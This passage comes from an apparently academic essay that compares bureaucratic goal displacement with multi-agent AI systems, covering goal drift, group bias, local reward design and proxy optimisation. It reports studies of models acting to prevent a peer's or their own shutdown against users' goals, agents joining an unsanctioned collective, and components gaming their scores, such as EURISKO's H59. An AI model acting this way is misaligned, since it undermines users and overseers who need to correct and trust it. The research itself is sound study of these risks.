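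If the full brief restored the safeguards and the unrelated brief did not, the narrowness came from missing information. If the safeguards stayed missing, the experimenters could remove the job title, then the colleagues' messages, to see which mattered. The agent should also have to choose between code that scores better on its own ticket and code that serves the client better, so that the test measures identification with a subgoal as well as forgetfulness.

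The version with the full brief would resemble Dearborn and Simon's experiment with the steel company case. An agent that knew the client's aim and still put its ticket first would match the sales executives more closely than anything in Shen and colleagues' transcripts does.

Several experiments on delegation come close to testing this. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found that several models carried out harmful requests more often when one copy delegated to another than when a single copy got the request directly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so less often. Controls in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) suggest that delegation isn't harmful in itself, since an equally capable subagent left the main agent's rate of harmful revisions unchanged. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to use subagents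 with agents that couldn't, on identical document-review tasks. The systems with subagents read more of the material, but their reports were still misleading when they left a review incomplete.

These experiments vary whether a system delegates, or to whom, so they can't isolate the effect of what a subagent knows. They do suggest that delegation doesn't always narrow a system's view, since subagents that each read one part of a file can together cover more of it than a single agent would.

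### When a temporary goal outlasts its purpose

Information can also narrow over time, because a long-running agent works from a growing record of its own past actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to the main goal. Profit was therefore an explicit means to that goal, and the experiment examined whether the agent would stop pursuing it on time.

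The agents, which ran on models from 2024, drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The agents were more likely to keep high-emission stocks they already held than to buy new ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions could not explain much of it. When they instead kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that the agents were partly continuing whatever pattern was already in their own record. Most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call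 the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran similar tests on newer models and measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

When an agent has invested its whole budget, this measure of drift is the share invested in the wrong stocks. The agents' goal was profit, and messages from worried stakeholders pushed them towards cutting emissions. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, some of them carried on in its direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered well after a similar handover, so the effect depends a lot on the task.

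In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote the instructions at the start of the context to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

This complicates the test for contextual narrowing. The old goal persisted after the instructions changed, not because anyone had changed the weights, but because the record of past actions was still in the context. An evaluator who changed only the instructions could mistake this for an internalised goal, so they should also give the new instructions to a fresh copy without the record. The persistence somewhat resembles an official's habits, but deleting the record should remove it.

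The gap between users' instructions and models' behaviour does not always keep growing. In *Drift No More?* (2025), it levelled off over long conversations, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

In *When the Means Become the End*, a draft written with Claude, Lalitha (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that language models repeat Merton's goal displacement whenever a prompt contains enough rules. The draft starts from a research note that had every required heading but didn't record why the paper mattered. Lalitha predicts that such failures become more common as prompts add format requirements, whereas people find the same requirements helpful. The draft proposes an experiment with light, moderate and heavy requirements and a human comparison group, but reports no results. It cites as support a web-navigation study in which agents did better when the researchers split one overloaded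 prompt between two roles. The study shows that overload can hurt performance, but it doesn't test whether format rules displace a purpose.

### Restricting information on purpose

Organisations sometimes keep information from people for good reason, as when a journal hides authors' names from reviewers. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a system that writes documents. One agent drafts the text. A second, the Corroborator, checks the draft's claims against the sources. A third, the Critic, judges the argument without access to the sources, since a reader who already knows them may not notice when the draft leaves something unexplained. The program controls which files each agent can open, so the Critic can't look at the sources even if another agent asks it to.

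A draft has to satisfy both checkers before it can go forward, and this requirement may matter more than the restriction itself. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, agents could carry on without a colleague who objected, but in Waites's system the writer can't leave out the Corroborator. The Corroborator's narrow job also serves the system's overall purpose, because a document with invented claims is bad however well it reads.

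Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator judged 52% of the drafts it checked to be fabricated. On one impossible assignment, the system first invented content, then refused and offered alternatives after five rounds of feedback. Waites presents these as observations from a working system, not a controlled experiment. The 52% figure is the Corroborator's own judgment, and all the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models. The system also wrote the paper's text, under human direction.

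Li and colleagues propose a different safeguard for rules that agents must not lose. A separate program would store each rule and check every critical action against it, so even a subagent that was never given the rule couldn't break it. This works only if someone can state the rule precisely enough for a program to check, which is easy for a rule like "do not delete the tests" but much harder for one like "do not exploit poor borrowers."

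## Whether models have counterparts of loyalty, identity, careers and socialization

The psychological view assumes that trained components have no loyalties, careers, identities or socialization. Components have no salaries or pensions, but language models may have learned some loyal behaviour from their training text, a vast amount of which was written by people who have loyalties.

### Group bias in what models write

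A simple test is whether models write more favourably about "us" than about "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "They are". Human sentences from the kind of web text used to train such models showed the same pattern, with odds 68% and 70% higher. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports similar gaps in Chinese.

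The models have evidently learned how people write about their own group and about others, but that doesn't mean a model counts itself as a member of any group. A novelist can likewise write a convincing speech for a nationalist without being one. When one model continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", the "we" was an imagined author's.

### Group bias in what models do

It is more informative to give the model something to decide. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, adapted Tajfel's experiment with the Bristol schoolboys for 15 OpenAI models and 3 Claude models. In the main version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate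 decisions, with different parts of this information missing. Chen scored each decision as

favouritism = points to own group's member − points to other group's member

In earlier versions of this test, agents could not keep any points. Under that rule and with no history of play, showing GPT-4.1 mini the group names raised its favouritism by 6.2 points out of 10. When Chen let the agent keep points for itself, the effect fell to 1.8. Across the twelve models with a large effect, the median effect fell from about 6 to about 2.

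Chen concludes that the large effect came mostly from free giving. But part of the fall in the effect occurs because an agent that keeps some points has fewer to divide unequally. In one variant, the agent kept about four points and favoured its own group by about 2.6. If it gave away the other six, its own group got roughly 4.3 and the other group 1.7, which is still a clear preference.

The history of play mattered more. When agents could keep points, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Some of this increase came from agents keeping less for themselves, but the favouritism also extended to strangers with the same group label, which looks like a growing attachment to the group. To check this, Chen replaced the real histories with invented ones. The table shows favouritism after three of the invented histories for five of the models.

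| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after an invented history in which their fellow members had done so, whereas an agent attached to its own group should have gone on favouring it at least a little. Chen concludes that the agents copy the behaviour they have observed and use the group labels to decide whom to apply it to. In another invented history, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and a member of the other group had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, although showing the group labels shifted some of them back towards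 their own group.

The size of these effects depends on the prompt. With free giving, the effect of a bare label varied by 3 to 5 points across wordings. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, while nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings.

Agents' statements also poorly predicted what they would give up points for. In one three-group experiment, a rival group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's own group for five rounds. None of the GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would leave, but when Chen offered to let them leave for 3 of their 10 points, all of them accepted. Group membership can therefore change what agents sacrifice as well as what they say, but these agents showed less loyalty in their choices than in their statements.

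### Favouring other models

Models might be more loyal to a group they really belong to, such as AI systems in general or copies of themselves. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item (a product, research paper or film), one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose the model-written description much more often than human judges did.

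Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether each model favoured its own text in particular. The analysis breaks down the share of choices that went to the model-written text:

share = average + appeal of the writer's text + chooser's general leaning + own-text bonus

The own-text bonus, which applies only when a model judges a description it wrote itself, was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a bonus of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely. The models mostly preferred the same text whichever of them had written it, and preferring a kind of text is not loyalty to its author.

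These models are now old, and another experiment that Żatuchin examined did find a bonus of about 15 points for a model's own text. But that text also restated what the model already believed, so the model may have been choosing the answer it agreed with.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to prevent another model's shutdown, overriding their users' goals, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. Nobody had told them to protect the other model, and they knew only about past interactions with it. A shared taste can't explain these results. The models protected cooperative peers more, which fits the idea that people favour their group because they expect favours in return. But they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

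This is the strongest evidence of something like loyalty, but it has other possible explanations. A model that has learned to avoid causing harm might protect anyone facing a loss. A loyal model would treat a fellow model differently from an outsider in the same position. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned collective in July 2026 because they believed that helping would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

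Loyalty to other models in general would also extend across departments, whereas the officials Merton described defended their own office against outsiders. A component with this loyalty would have no more reason to favour the purchasing agent than the factory agent, but it might be a poor choice for checking the work of either.

### Assigned roles and trained characters

A human identity can outlast the setting that produced it. A cadet who sees himself as an officer still does so on holiday. Chen tested how long a group label lasts by moving agents to a new group after ten rounds of play. Each agent then divided points between two strangers, one from its old group and one from its new one. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the stranger from the new group. GPT-5.6 Terra did so by 9.8 points out of 10.

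On GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, between 79% and 89% of agents still said they preferred their old group, while giving their points to the new one. Copying can explain how they gave points, because these agents had mostly seen members favour their own groups, and an agent that applies this norm after a move will favour its new group. Agents on several models kept rewarding old companions who had been generous to them, but they didn't extend this to strangers from the old group.

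A role in the prompt therefore resembles what Ashforth and colleagues call situated identification, which depends on cues and fades without them. If the steel buyer moved to the factory, he would probably keep some of purchasing's outlook. An AI agent switched to the factory's job description might drop that outlook at once, unless it also carried a long record of its earlier work.

A character trained into the weights is more durable than one assigned in a prompt, because deleting the prompt doesn't remove it. Hu and colleagues further trained several small, older models on social media posts by either American Republicans or Democrats. The Republican version of GPT-2, given only the words "They are", continued with "the evil Democrats who have failed America", though no prompt had assigned it a party.

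Claude Opus 5.5 may be an example of a more useful trained character. In Chen's invented histories, it copied its group's generosity towards the other side but barely copied the group's favouritism towards its own members. Chen gave all the models the same prompts, so its difference from the other models probably comes from training, although the experiment could not show which part of training was responsible.

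Training can thus limit how much an assigned role changes a model's behaviour. Every copy of the model also has the same character. If one model runs the purchasing agent, the factory agent and the project manager, that shared character gives no agent a reason to favour its own department. Developers would have to train the roles separately to give them lasting differences in character.

### Selection in place of a career

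Components that score well are kept in use, much as officials who please their superiors are promoted. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and use the ones that score best. They also try different prompts and ways of dividing up roles, and keep the most successful.

Selection can produce a narrow component even if nothing in the system cares about being selected. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts for a customer-service agent and keeps the one that closes the most complaints. Suppose also that each prompt has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of producing an agent that closes complaints without resolving them, and that such an agent always closes more than an honest one. The developer will end up with a dishonest agent if at least one of the 20 prompts produces one:

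1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

So the chance of choosing an agent that fails the customers is 88%. The agents don't have to know about the contest, and it doesn't change them.

An official who wants a promotion works out what his superiors will measure and adapts to it. If he hears that the criteria have changed, he can adjust his conduct the same day, whereas a selected agent behaves as before until the developer runs another selection.

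An experimenter could use this difference as a test. They would tell one group of agents that a new score will decide whether they stay in use, and tell a control group that the developer is recording the same score but won't use it. The control is needed because an agent might treat any mention of a score as a hint about what the user wants. If only the first group changed its behaviour, its agents would be acting as if they wanted to be kept.

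Selection without that motive is closer to the recruitment of the hospital's infection control team than to a career. But a model might still acquire something like ambition. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* also reports that models acted to preserve themselves, and did so more when a peer was present. Wanting to keep running would give a component a reason to do well on whatever measure determined whether it was kept. A career also offers advancement, though, and Chen's agents showed little interest in advancement. In one experiment, three groups started with very different amounts of wealth, and Chen made 2,304 offers to let an agent change group for free. Agents on eight of the 15 OpenAI models accepted none of the offers, and agents on six more accepted at most 10%.

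Indifference to points doesn't explain this, because agents on most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points before they had any history with the others. But an agent's own wealth stayed the same when it moved, so joining a richer group brought more status than money. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how agents would respond to a reward they themselves received.

### Training and messages as socialization

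Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents, which is a little like growing up in a culture. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which is the closest counterpart to an employee's induction. Once the model is deployed, messages from other agents can act as peer pressure.

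A counterpart to recruitment is harder to find in models. The hospital's infection control team and its finance office attract different people, but copies of one model all have the same background. The comparison works better when developers choose different models for different roles.

Induction at West Point builds a group identity, whereas post-training seems to weaken group bias, at least in wording. Hu and colleagues found that models tuned on people's preferences tended to show less favour towards "us" and less hostility towards "them" than before tuning. They had to use a different prompt for the tuned models, which may account for some of the difference. In the Chinese models, instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in positive and negative wording, but a gap in toxic language was more persistent.

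Training on partisan posts increased the bias in Hu and colleagues' models. The odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "We are" than for "They are" before this training, and 361% higher afterwards. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "They are" than for "We are" before it, and 550% higher afterwards.

They then trained GPT-2 again on the same posts, leaving out the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them", and the bias ended up near or below its original level. A military academy could not run this experiment, because it would have to train the same cadet twice with different lessons. The result is good evidence that a model picks up the attitudes in its training text, much as a docile newcomer picks up those of colleagues. But the model was very small, and the experiment tested only what it writes.

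Peer pressure affects models' answers as well as their attitudes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 models questions with one correct answer. Each model also saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. A sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, such as Blue or Green, and labels showed the others' groups. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to the wrong answer, with figures for people from an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990).

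| | No groups mentioned | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 58% | 8% |
| Models answering directly | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Models reasoning first | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The tasks differed, so the pattern of results is more informative than the levels of conformity. Group membership moved the models in the same direction as people, but much less. When the models reasoned before answering, their overall conformity halved and the average effects of group membership were no longer statistically significant. This fits Simon's link between docility and the effort of checking what one is told.

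A correct answer from one participant did not always make models less likely to follow a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct participant came from the other group, models that answered directly followed the majority 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody gave the right answer. A purchasing agent might similarly side with its colleagues more often after the factory agent objects, although Soffer and colleagues did not test groups with different jobs.

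Peers can also affect what agents make sacrifices for. In one of Chen's experiments, a member of the agent's group cheated, and nearly all the agents on most models gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheat. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that did so fell to 44% on GPT-4.1 and 8% on o3.

Such influence can reinforce itself. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) measured how a language model's opinions and trust changed as it read messages. The model tended to trust a speaker more after a message it agreed with, and to move away from the conclusions of an analyst with a poor record. Agents that started with slightly different views could therefore come to trust only those who already agreed with them.

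However, deleting the messages should undo this kind of socialization. Chen did something close to this by giving the other participants new names and hiding their group labels, so that agents couldn't connect them with the record of play. Favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. An official's twenty years in the same office can't be deleted, and messages would have a comparable lasting effect only if developers later used them to train the model.

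### How close each counterpart comes

The three grades of analogue give a different result for each human cause.

| Cause | Same outcome | Same causal role | Same underlying mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Partial: models protected peers against users' instructions, but had no unit target to defend | Weak: a group label has some effect, but observed behaviour explains more | No good evidence of attachment to a group |
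| Identity | Untested for departmental targets | Partial: a prompted role can steer choices while it is present, and a trained character lasts longer | No evidence of a self-concept with feelings attached |
| Careers | Possible through selection of narrow components | Weak: selection does the work of recruitment, and nobody has shown that components seek advancement | No evidence of ambition for a career |
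| Socialization | Partial: agents adopt their peers' mistakes | Good for group bias: changing the training text or the peers' messages changes behaviour | Unclear: models also accept things without checking them, but learn very differently |

The psychological view's premise is therefore nearly right about careers but wrong about socialization, if that means taking on the attitudes of one's teachers and peers. It is partly right about loyalty and identity, because models reproduce some of the behaviour but show no clear signs of the attachment behind it.

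Even so, none of these influences naturally follows the divisions between roles when every role runs on the same weights. Training each component on its own reward could build lasting differences between them into the weights, whether or not the components had anything like loyalty or ambition.

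## When a component's own reward conflicts with the system's goal

On the training view, developers train components on local rewards, and those rewards diverge from the global goal. Both claims are about scores, so an engineer can check them without knowing what a component has learned internally.

Local rewards are a normal part of building systems from separate modules, and developers have good reasons to use them. The calculation behind end-to-end training usually can't pass through steps such as a web search or a call to another company's model. The components may also have different kinds of settings, such as weights, a prompt, or the number of documents to fetch. Running the whole system to score every small change also takes a lot of computation. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes these obstacles and notes that earlier methods mostly improved one kind of setting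 at a time. How far local rewards diverge from the global goal varies from one reward to another.

### Local–global alignment

Wu and colleagues give a formal test. Suppose a component could respond to its input with either output *a* or output *b*. Let *r* be its local reward and *R* the score of the whole system. The local reward is aligned if, for every input and every pair of outputs,

r(a) ≥ r(b) implies E[R | a] ≥ E[R | b]

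E stands for the expected value, because the later components may behave somewhat randomly.

Only the order of the outputs matters, so the local reward can be on any scale. But two outputs with the same local reward must be equally good for the system, because the condition applies in both directions. A plain count of wrong words gives the same score to a transcript that drops one "um" and a transcript that drops one "not", so it fails the test even when it doesn't rank the worse transcript higher.

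A reward that a developer writes by hand may fail in this way, so Wu and colleagues built a system, Optimas, that learns a local reward for each component from the final results. It runs the product as far as the component and gets two candidate outputs. It then runs the later components several times on each candidate and averages the final scores. The candidate with the higher average counts as the better one. After collecting many such pairs, Optimas trains a language model to give the better candidate a higher reward, using

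loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both candidates get the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better one is 2 points ahead, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

Optimas then picks a component at random and changes it to increase its local reward, using reinforcement learning for weights and trying out alternatives for prompts. It keeps the change only if the whole system also scores higher on a small set of validation examples.

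The rewards are aligned only for the current configuration of the other components. Suppose a translator garbles any sentence that contains an "um". Rewarding the transcriber for removing every "um" may then make sense, even if it occasionally drops a real word. If the developers install a translator that ignores "um"s, the same reward makes the translations worse, even though the transcriber hasn't changed. Changing one component can also give later components inputs unlike those their rewards were trained on. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change it keeps and uses them to update the rewards.

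A component can also drift from the system's goal while its own weights stay fixed, because the rest of the system has changed. Similarly, a firm's target price for steel may suit its factory until the factory buys machines that need a purer grade.

### How well the learned rewards worked

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, each with several components. The table gives scores out of 100 on each task's own measure.

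| Task | Before optimisation | Best competing method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a product | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Answering questions from several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The Optimas paper reports an average improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two of the tasks it calculates the improvement from a score that wasn't the highest baseline in its results. Using the highest baseline for every task gives an average of 10.6%. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The product test had only 99 users, so Optimas got about two more of them right than the best competing method.

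They also tested the rewards themselves, by taking pairs of outputs from the same component and checking how often a reward gave the higher score to the one that led to the better final result. The learned rewards did so 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on the coding task. GPT-4o, given 20 examples to guide it, chose correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. It is evidently hard to judge by inspection which intermediate output will help the rest of the system, and a developer who writes a local reward by hand is making much the same kind of judgment.

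Even the learned rewards got about one pair in five wrong, so the check on the whole system matters. Optimas also changes only one component at a time, a limit that better rewards wouldn't remove. Its convergence proof shows only that no change to a single component would improve the final system. Improvement might still require changing two components together, just as a purchasing department and a factory might both have to switch to a new alloy.

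### Difference rewards

A developer can also build a reward that is aligned from the start. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied what to reward when many learning programs share one overall objective. Let *z* be the outputs of all the components together and G the global reward. One of their solutions, now usually called a difference reward, gives component *i*

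D_i = G(z) − G(z with component *i*'s output replaced by a default)

Now compare two outputs, *a* and *b*, that the component could produce while the others stay the same:

D_i(a) − D_i(b) = [G(a) − G(default)] − [G(b) − G(default)] = G(a) − G(b)

The default term doesn't depend on what the component did, so it cancels when you compare two outputs. Switching from one output to another changes the component's reward by exactly as much as it changes the global reward, whatever default the developer picks.

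Using G itself as every component's reward would also keep the rewards aligned with the system's goal, but it would make credit assignment hard. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which work better in small companies than in large ones, where an employee can hardly see how her work affects the share price. Subtracting the default term removes much of the other components' contribution from each component's reward.

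They also apply difference rewards to computer networks. A conventional router sends each packet of data by the route it estimates to be fastest, regardless of the congestion this causes for others. In their simulations, routers trained on a difference reward moved substantially more data than the best possible version of the conventional system, even though the conventional routers had information that the trained ones lacked. The conventional routers harmed the network just by sending their own packets the quickest way, without human motives such as loyalty or career interest.

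The same conflict can arise inside a single product. Suppose a retriever finds passages that seem relevant in a firm's documents, and a language model uses them to answer questions. The retriever can return 3 passages or 10, with the following results.

| Retriever's output | Total relevance | Answer is right | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passages | 2.1 | 90% | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| 10 passages | 6.0 | 70% | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
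| Default | – | 40% | 0 |

If the developers reward total relevance, training will favour 10 passages. The seven extra passages have an average relevance of 0.56, so each adds to the total, but together they distract the model from the ones it needs. The difference reward favours 3 passages. If the default output led to a right answer only 10% of the time, the difference reward would be 0.80 for 3 passages and 0.60 for 10, still a gap of 0.20.

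Rewarding average relevance would also pick 3 passages here (0.7 against 0.6). But it would rank a single passage with a relevance of 0.9 above both, even if that passage contained only half the answer. If the developers switched to a language model that answered correctly 95% of the time with 10 passages, they would have to recalculate the difference rewards, which would then favour 10 passages.

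Real conflicts can be much milder. Wu and colleagues tested a retriever at seven settings, from 1 passage to 25. The learned local reward was highest at 5 passages and the system's score at 10, but the scores at those two settings were almost the same. Of the 21 pairs of settings, 17 had the same order under the local reward and the system's score. The number of passages is set in a configuration file, so the conflict doesn't depend on the retriever having a goal.

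Difference rewards take extra computation because a developer has to run the later components again with the default output or use a model to estimate the result, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains. For teams of language-model agents, the amount of computation grows with the record of messages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) names as a limitation of one such method.

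The default can also cause problems. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each examine one region of a scan and another agent combines their findings. Rewarding each regional agent by how much worse the report was without its findings worked less well than giving all the agents the same reward. The individual rewards partly measured how well the combining agent handled missing findings, which it had not been trained to do. The cancellation in the formula still holds, but an erratic default term adds noise to every reward.

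*The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes replacing an agent's message with another it could have sent and rerunning everything that follows. This measures how good the message was, whereas removing the agent measures how much the team needs it.

### A program that took credit

A component can also raise its own score by interfering with how the score is calculated. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name that Lenat built at Stanford to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb for making further discoveries. The program gave each concept and heuristic a "worth" of up to 1,000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. Other things being equal, it gave priority to heuristics with a higher worth.

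One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. They eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

An employee who did this would probably be after a promotion, but H59 had no self-interest. It was a short piece of code that EURISKO had produced by modifying other code. Another heuristic shows this even more clearly. It recommended deleting every heuristic the program had created, and was itself one of the first selected for deletion.

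A difference reward would have given H59 nothing for adding its name, because the program would have made the same conjectures if H59 had done nothing. But the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could have tampered with that calculation as well. Lenat's team finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics couldn't modify it.

Lenat doesn't say how much H59 harmed the program's discoveries, so the case shows more clearly that a heuristic's score can fail to reflect its usefulness than that this harms the whole program. EURISKO also had no neural network, and a heuristic's score affected how often the program used it, not what the heuristic contained. H59 is therefore closer to the selected customer-service agent than to a component that learned a goal from a reward.

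### Subsystem alignment and bounded subgoals

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that any agent made of parts faces a risk of this kind. An agent that doesn't yet know how to solve a problem has to break it into smaller computations, because thinking is not a single, indivisible act. It then has to make sure that the parts don't work against one another or pursue goals that nobody intended, a problem the paper calls subsystem alignment.

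The problem gets harder as the parts become more capable. An agent that searches for the best solution to a subproblem gets whatever does best on the description of the subproblem. With more computing power, the search can find solutions that exploit gaps in the description, where a weaker search might find only sensible ones. Demski and Garrabrant link this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

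Suppose a delivery company's AI has one part that forecasts demand and another that sets prices. If the company rewards the forecaster for accuracy and also lets it influence prices, the forecaster could earn more reward by keeping demand steady than by improving its forecasts. It might then push prices up for customers to make demand match its forecasts.

One reply is that subgoals can be bounded. Simon's typist can focus only on the letter because she stops when she finishes it, and a component can be given a time limit and a short list of permitted actions. If the forecaster can only output a number, and its developers train it on past demand, it can't increase its reward by steadying the market.

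Bounding what a component can do works well against components that grab influence or tamper with their scores, and Lenat's repair was such a bound. It works less well against bad choices within the bounds. The retriever can only return passages, but it can still make the bad choice of returning 10 of them. Someone also has to choose the bounds, which requires some idea of what might go wrong.

Developers do have an advantage over managers here. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that an entity can freely set the goals of its own subsystems, but not of those run by another entity with some autonomy. A developer can quickly replace the retriever's reward, but a new bonus may not change what else a purchasing manager wants.

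### When a divergent measure does harm

A local reward usually leaves out something that matters, as in Kerr's cases of organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. This doesn't always make things worse, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when it does, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). The model describes a situation by several features, such as how many complaints a customer-service agent closes and how well it solves them. The true value depends on all the features, while the proxy measures only some. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

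In this model, maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature, which would raise the proxy further.

Neth gives a simple example with two features, *x* and *y*. Let *x* be the number of complaints closed and *y* the quality of the solutions, in arbitrary units. The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is

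2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The agent does best by setting both features to 3.32, for a value of 6.64. If its reward counts only closed complaints, training pushes it towards x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of 4.25. That is worse than if it had started with both features at 3 and stayed there, for a value of 6, but slightly better than if it had stayed at 2 for both, for a value of 4.

Neth proposes two conditions that distinguish such cases. Under "Minimal Balance", the best possible outcomes all keep some unmeasured feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present. Under "Actual Balance", some unmeasured feature is above its floor now, and every outcome that puts it at its floor is worse than the present one, so maximising the proxy does harm. The agent that starts with both features at 3 meets this stricter condition, unlike the agent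 that starts with both at 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a different condition, under which maximising the proxy can do any amount of harm if the floors are low enough. Neth objects that the floors may not be that low. The condition also excludes every case where the possible harm is limited, although a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

Developers can bound the agent's subgoal by setting a floor on quality. If they reject any solution with quality below 3, the agent that maximises closed complaints ends up at x = 3.58 and y = 3. That outcome is worth 6.58, almost as much as the best possible one, even though the agent's reward still ignores quality. But the developers have to measure quality well enough to enforce the floor, and people often use a proxy because they can't measure quality that well.

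The result also describes only where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. A lightly trained component may stop while optimising its local reward still improves the system. Neth therefore considers stopping when the true value starts to fall, then building a better proxy and starting again. But people may not know when the true value is falling. This is often a problem in public policy, where effects may be slow and have many causes.

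A developer who can run the whole system on test cases is in a better position. Optimas does something close to what Neth suggests, since it rejects changes that don't improve the global score and keeps updating its local rewards. But the global score is also a proxy. When the task was to answer questions from several documents, Wu and colleagues found that a learned local reward gave higher scores to short answers, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length. The global score measured how closely an answer's wording matched a reference answer, so extra words lowered it. A user who wanted an explanation would have been worse off, even though the local and global rewards agreed.

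## Whether training on a local reward leaves a lasting goal

A local reward that diverges from the global goal determines what training favours, but not what remains in the component afterwards. The training view's third premise is that training leaves the component with a lasting goal shaped by the reward. The comparison with identification depends on this premise, because an official who identifies with his department's target keeps pursuing it after the bonus ends.

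Suppose developers train a component to write code for a larger product, rewarding it for passing imperfect tests. After training, its code passes nearly all the tests but often fails for the product's users. Four things in its weights could explain this.

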